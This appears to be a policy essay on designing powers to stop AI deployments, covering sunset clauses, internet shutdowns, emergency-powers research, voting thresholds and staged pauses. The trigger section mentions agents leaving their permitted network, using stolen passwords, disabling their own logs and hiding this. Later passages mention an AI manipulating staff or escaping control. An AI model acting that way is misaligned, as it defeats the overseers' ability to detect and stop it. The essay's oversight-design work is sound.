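A date is the simplest trigger, since nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which certain state agencies would close on fixed dates unless legislators voted to keep them. About three dozen states had passed similar laws by the early 1980s. By 1990 roughly a dozen had repealed or suspended them, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

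Professional licensing shows how weak the effect can be. Many states regularly review the boards that license occupations, and some reviewers have recommended ending licensing for an occupation. But the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found in 2015 that states had done so only eight times in forty years. License holders have a strong reason to defend licensing at the review, while customers who might pay less without it rarely attend.

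Texas has taken its sunset law more seriously. A commission with its own staff reviews each agency, usually every twelve years, and the state has abolished roughly forty agencies outright since the late 1970s. The reviews also lead to changes in the agencies that survive, and these changes may be the reviews' main benefit.

The deadline can also become a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held back the renewal to force a special session on unrelated bills. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board. A hospital that depended on an AI system could similarly risk losing it if the system's permission expired during a political dispute.

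The Texas experience suggests that a sunset clause for an AI system needs independent reviewers with enough staff, and that the regulator should have options between full renewal and closure. For example, the regulator could renew a permission for fewer uses, or for six months while the company fixes a problem.

### Which AI triggers could work

The American stock market circuit breaker works smoothly largely because its signal is simple. The signal is a single number, a stock index, and the company that calculates it does not decide whether to halt trading. AI has no comparable measure of danger. Company capability thresholds and the incident definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act both require somebody to interpret the evidence.

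Some events inside a computer system are easier to measure. Software can detect an agent connecting to a machine outside its permitted network, using a password nobody gave it, or switching off its own activity log. A capable agent might try to hide these actions, so the records should be on machines it cannot reach. Such signals cover only some dangers, but they could justify an automatic halt before anyone knows why the agent is misbehaving.

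The halt must also do little harm if the alarm is false. Cutting one agent off from the internet for an hour will usually meet this condition, unless the agent is in the middle of something like a payment or a medical procedure. Rolling a chatbot back to last week's version might also meet it, but withdrawing a frontier model that thousands of organisations use will not.

Regulators can make a stop less disruptive in advance. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough. Similarly, a regulator could allow an AI system in emergency care only if the hospital has shown that it can manage without the system for a day. The firms that distribute US stock market data test the circuit breaker four times a year, and practice would help with AI systems too, since a planned hour without one would show customers whether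 their fallback works.

Stock exchanges can simply resume trading when a 15-minute halt ends. This automatic restart suits a trigger that will sometimes stop a healthy system. A faulty aircraft or AI model will still be faulty when the time runs out, so somebody has to find the problem and check the repair. AI triggers could combine the two approaches. An automatic halt might lapse after 48 hours unless the holder found a reason to extend it and published a list of what the company had to fix. As with the 737 MAX, the holder should be able to add to that list if investigators found new problems.

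For withdrawing a whole model, case-by-case judgment is still better than an automatic trigger, because the signals are ambiguous and a mistake would do serious harm. But a law could set in advance what happens while the evidence is incomplete. It could require the company to suspend new sign-ups and the riskiest uses within a day of a credible warning, and give officials a week to lift those limits or order a withdrawal. If they did neither, the limits would stay in place until they decided, so officials could no longer leave the system running unchanged by asking for more data.

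## When the power to stop is abused

Rules that limit an AI system while officials gather evidence would prevent some failures to stop a harmful system. They would also help an official who wanted to switch off a harmless system for political reasons. Governments have stopped too few AI systems to show how often this would happen, but they switch off internet services hundreds of times a year. An internet shutdown resembles an order to withdraw an AI model because it takes a digital service away from many people at once, and private companies usually have to carry it out.

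### A record year for internet shutdowns

In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025 for the digital rights group Access Now, the most since the group began counting in 2016. The count includes complete blackouts, deliberately slowed connections and blocks on single services such as Telegram.

Access Now campaigns against all shutdowns, but its count of them is probably too low. Access Now lists 20 shutdowns by the Russian government, although its report *When repression meets resistance* (2026) says there may have been hundreds or thousands of disruptions across the country. The group also counts an exam period as one shutdown, however many times the connection is cut.

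| Occasion | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. The conflict figure includes airstrikes on telecoms equipment and jamming by foreign armies, which have little in common with an order to a company. The other three rows are a better guide to how governments might use a power to stop AI deployments.

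Governments that explained a shutdown during a protest usually cited national security or public safety, though most of these shutdowns coincided with anti-government or opposition-party protests. In two-thirds of cases, the authorities did not publicly acknowledge the shutdown. Russia's government said it was defending against drones, but it also cut connections in places that drones had not attacked.

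Officials can misuse a power to stop a service without wanting to silence anyone. Iraqi authorities cut the internet nationwide 36 times between May and September 2025, saying they wanted to stop students from cheating on exams, and that may well be true. Once officials have a switch that works, they may use it on problems that are much too small for it.

Rosson and Anthonio found 70 internet shutdowns in 21 countries that coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses. In October 2025, Tanzania's government cut off internet access across the whole country for five days around an election while its forces shot protesters. People recorded the violence on their phones and released most of the evidence after the connection returned.

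### Togo slows the internet for nine weeks

On June 26, 2025, protests broke out in Togo against a new constitution that had allowed Faure Gnassingbé, the country's leader since 2005, to take a post without term limits. Seven people reportedly died in the crackdown, and the authorities arrested about 60. The government blocked Facebook, YouTube, Signal, Telegram and the search engine DuckDuckGo, in some cases for three months.

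From July 1 to September 5, the authorities also made internet connections almost unusably slow from 9 a.m. to midnight every day, for a total of about 1,000 hours over 67 days. A daily schedule that lasted this long looks more like a policy than a response to an emergency.

Togo's government had similarly shut down internet access during protests in September 2017. Amnesty International's Togolese branch and other groups challenged the shutdown in the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc. The government argued that the protests had threatened national security. In June 2020 the court accepted that security can justify limits on communication, but found that no Togolese law had authorised this one. It held that the shutdown violated freedom of expression, and ordered the government to pay compensation and prevent another shutdown.

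The ruling came almost three years after the shutdown, and the events of 2025 suggest that it did not deter the government for long. The court's reasoning may still help people challenge shutdowns in other countries. In 2025 the court also declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful, and campaigners in Kenya have challenged four shutdowns in that country's High Court.

India's Supreme Court went further in January 2020, in a case about an internet blackout in Kashmir. It ruled that officials may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must publish their orders so that people can challenge them. But it left officials to review the Kashmir blackout, and full-speed mobile internet did not return there for another year. India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025, more than any country except Myanmar.

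Losing an AI model is usually less serious than losing the internet, because people can still call an ambulance or read the news. The difference will shrink if more people get their information from AI. A government could then use a safety order to remove a chatbot that answered questions about election fraud or police killings. Orders in a democracy can also raise suspicions of abuse. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did so after a federal judge had found an earlier Pentagon measure against the company unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

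### Whether emergency powers weaken democracies

A state of emergency temporarily gives a government extra powers, usually by weakening parliament and the courts and suspending some rights. An emergency power over AI would be much narrower, but research on states of emergency shows what governments tend to do when normal limits loosen.

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. In the study, democracies were 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency, after allowing for differences such as economic development and inequality. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney,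 2020), put the figure at 75%.

These percentages compare two risks, so they can sound more alarming than they are. If 2 in 100 democracies started to decline in a normal year, a 75% increase would raise that to 3.5 in 100 in a year of emergency, and most democracies would still not start to decline.

It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause the decline in democracy. A war or an attempted coup can lead a government to declare an emergency and damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans to seize more power has a reason to declare one too. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The coup attempt was real, but Turkish democracy had been weakening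 for years. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test because governments can't stage them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, examined disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how much power it gives the executive in an emergency, including powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. They expected stronger powers to save lives.

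Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. In their main estimate, a score for emergency powers one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves.

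The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which weakens that explanation. If misuse of the powers caused the deaths, the effect should be stronger when the powers were in force, though Bjørnskov and Voigt had too little data to measure the difference precisely. They found no sign that disaster-prone countries write more generous constitutions. But countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse emergency services for reasons the study did not capture.

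A third line of research looks at whether governments follow their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13%. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. One possible explanation is that those countries have more rules to break, but the finding still gives reason not to assume that an established democracy would use a power over AI lawfully.

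Governments that lack an emergency power improvise, so withholding one does not prevent abuse either. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government issued so many presidential orders through "quasi-emergency mechanisms" that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. American officials also improvised when they applied export controls to Anthropic. A written power with clear limits may be safer than an old law stretched to cover a new case, if the limits work.

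### How honest holders can stop too much

Even if nobody abuses a power to stop AI systems, sharing it widely can cause too many false alarms. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several people who all want what is best for the group can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies only on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits.

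Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, when several regulators can each stop an AI model, the most alarmed of them can stop it even if the others disagree.

Suppose a model is safe, but each holder of the power to stop it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it must be stopped. If N holders make their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one holder, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. The volunteer's dilemma is the reverse problem, in which a large group is too slow to act because whoever acts ends up worse off. Which problem is worse depends largely on whether holders are worse off for stopping a system.

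Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Before acting, a person could discuss the evidence, for example, or treat the fact that nobody else has acted as a sign that they may be wrong.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has often been valuable, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Robodebt supports this argument. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, correctly ruled against income averaging in 2017, while most officials with more power said nothing. If people risk their careers by speaking up, their silence is weak evidence that a system is safe.

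### What a second vote changes

A voting rule lets several holders keep the power to stop a system but prevents any one of them from using it alone. The table assumes five holders, each with a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to stop a safe system and a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a safe system | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
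| 1 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 17% |

Requiring two of the five votes instead of one cuts false alarms by 90% and misses only about 3% of real dangers. Requiring three prevents most of the remaining false alarms but misses 16% of real dangers. If all five must agree, they will usually fail to stop a dangerous system, which is a serious problem for any international body that acts by consensus.

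The best rule also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose five officials review 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. If one vote is enough to stop a model, they will stop about 224 safe ones. Requiring two votes reduces that to about 22 but misses roughly 0.3 more dangerous models on average. The second vote is worth requiring unless a missed stop is at least about 700 times as harmful as a false alarm. A third vote prevents about 21 more false alarms but misses another 1.3 dangerous models, so it is worth requiring only if a missed stop is less than about 16 times as harmful as a false alarm.

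A single voting rule for every AI system would probably be wrong for many of them. If a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice, failing to stop it may well be less than 16 times as harmful as stopping it needlessly, so requiring three votes to stop it would be reasonable. If an agent may be breaking into hospital networks, the ratio could be far higher, and requiring only one or two votes would be better.

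### Shared mistakes

The table also assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. Five regulators may all rely on the same faulty test or the same intelligence report. If they always made the same mistakes together, they would wrongly stop a safe system 5% of the time and recognise a dangerous one 70% of the time, whether the rule required one vote or five.

Partly shared mistakes are more realistic. Suppose each holder still has a 5% chance of error overall, but two percentage points of that come from a misleading report that convinces all five. Requiring three votes now leaves about a 2% chance of a false alarm instead of 0.1%, because the rule removes most of the independent mistakes but hardly any of the shared ones.

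When several people hold the power to stop a deployment, having holders who see different evidence is worth more than adding holders who read the same report. One might test the model, another might examine the company's records, and a third might hear from customers. They should also owe their jobs to different people. If a president can fire all five members of a panel, they may all vote as the president wants, and the panel then offers little more protection than a single official. If the president controls only one member, the president can still order a stop through that member when one vote is enough, but not when three are required.

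### Making renewal harder over time

The vote needed to extend an emergency can also rise as the emergency continues. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A president could act alone for a week or two while legislators assembled. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months or so. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, with a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

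Ackerman's rule lets an emergency start quickly but makes it hard to sustain permanently, because a fairly small minority can eventually end it. It also puts the burden on whoever wants to extend the emergency. Under an ordinary sunset clause, renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. Officials in the Indian state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months in 2023 by issuing one short order after another.

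Requiring a larger majority for each extension does not help much while people are still afraid. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. In July 2016, days after an attack in Nice, the National Assembly approved an extension by 489 votes to 26, far above Ackerman's highest threshold. By the time the emergency ended in 2017, a new law had made some of its powers permanent.

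For AI, a five-member panel could use the same principle, with two votes needed to stop a model for a week and four to keep it off for months. If each member had only a 70% chance of recognising the danger, four votes would be too many, since the panel would extend the stop for a dangerous model only 53% of the time. But investigators learn more over time, and if each member's chance rose to 95%, the panel would extend the stop 98% of the time. If the evidence does not improve, that may be a reason to end the stop.

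Ackerman's rule is riskier for AI deployments than for civil rights, because ending a stop puts a possibly dangerous product back on sale, while ending an emergency restores citizens' freedom. A company could get its model restored by persuading only two of the five members. It would be safer if a failed vote ended the full withdrawal but left narrower limits in place, such as a ban on the riskiest uses, until the company had met published conditions.

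### Published reasons and court review

An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, finds no strong evidence that constitutional safeguards prevent abuse of emergency powers. It contrasts Mexico, which has declared a state of emergency only once, in 1942, with countries such as Egypt, which have lived under almost permanent emergencies despite formal limits. Mexico's current safeguards date from 2011, so they cannot explain why it declared so few emergencies before then. Complicated safeguards might even backfire. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that declarations were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because governments in a hurry skipped the extra step.

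A duty to publish reasons is simpler, and outsiders can see at once whether a government has complied. A judge can also check the reasons. Perez notes that Anthropic accepted in June 2026 that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials may have to withhold details that would help attackers, but they could still publish the type of danger, the legal basis and the conditions for reopening.

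A dispute over oil drilling shows how a judge can use the published reasons for an order to stop. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting an enormous oil spill. On May 28, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued on June 7.

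Fifteen days later, on June 22, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He accepted that the explosion was a disaster but found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure meant all the others were dangerous. The department had relied on a safety report whose summary implied that outside engineers supported the moratorium. The engineers had reviewed the report's safety recommendations but not the six-month halt, and several objected publicly.

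The government lost in court but largely got what it wanted. An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling, and on July 12 the Interior Department issued a new moratorium with a longer explanation. The new moratorium covered mostly the same rigs but defined them by their equipment instead of the depth of the water. The department lifted it on October 12, several weeks early, but took until the end of February 2011 to approve a deepwater well of the kind it had halted. Feldman found the department in contempt, but an appeals court overturned that finding in 2012 because his order had not forbidden a new moratorium.

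Court review partly worked. Feldman made the department give better reasons, and he ruled quickly enough to make a difference. But officials could still replace a blocked order with a similar one, and then delay permits without any order. A law on AI shutdowns could limit this by requiring new evidence for a second order against the same model and setting a deadline for deciding whether the model can return to use.

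Feldman's ruling would also be hard to repeat against an order like the one in June 2026. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The export control law of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from such review. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute, but those grounds are narrower.

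### Short pauses that anyone can start

Most of these safeguards slow down the person who wants to stop a system, which is dangerous when minutes matter. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every kind of thinking). To avoid the delay, she suggests letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once and requiring approval from increasingly senior people only for longer pauses.

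| Stage | Who decides | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Any member of the technical staff | A suspicion of extreme and imminent danger |
| Within the hour | Internal compliance and risk teams | A written justification |
| Several hours later | The board and a senior government official | A threat that the teams consider credible |
| Restart | The board | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue |

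One designated person would carry out each halt. This person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the arrangement to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

The voting arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose any one of five people can pause a system for an hour, and three must agree to keep it off. They would wrongly pause a safe system 23% of the time, but only for an hour, and would wrongly extend the pause 0.1% of the time. They would almost always pause a dangerous system for at least an hour. If the evidence gathered in that hour raised each person's chance of recognising the danger from 70% to 90%, the chance of three agreeing to extend the pause would rise from 84% to 99%.

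Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could use the power for sabotage. She considers letting staff only request a pause, but worries that a review might take too long if an AI system could escape control within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the damage a saboteur can do. But without a rule against a second pause on the same evidence, one person could stop the work every hour, much as Manipur's officials kept renewing their orders.

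Her proposal concerns training, where a pause delays the project but does not interrupt service to customers. An hour without a deployed model could disrupt a hospital or a payment system. Junior staff at an AI company could therefore be allowed to cut off a single agent, block its access to outside tools or stop new sign-ups, while a complete shutdown would need a second person's agreement. A government official could have similar powers for a day, and any extension would need approval from a panel whose members the official did not appoint.
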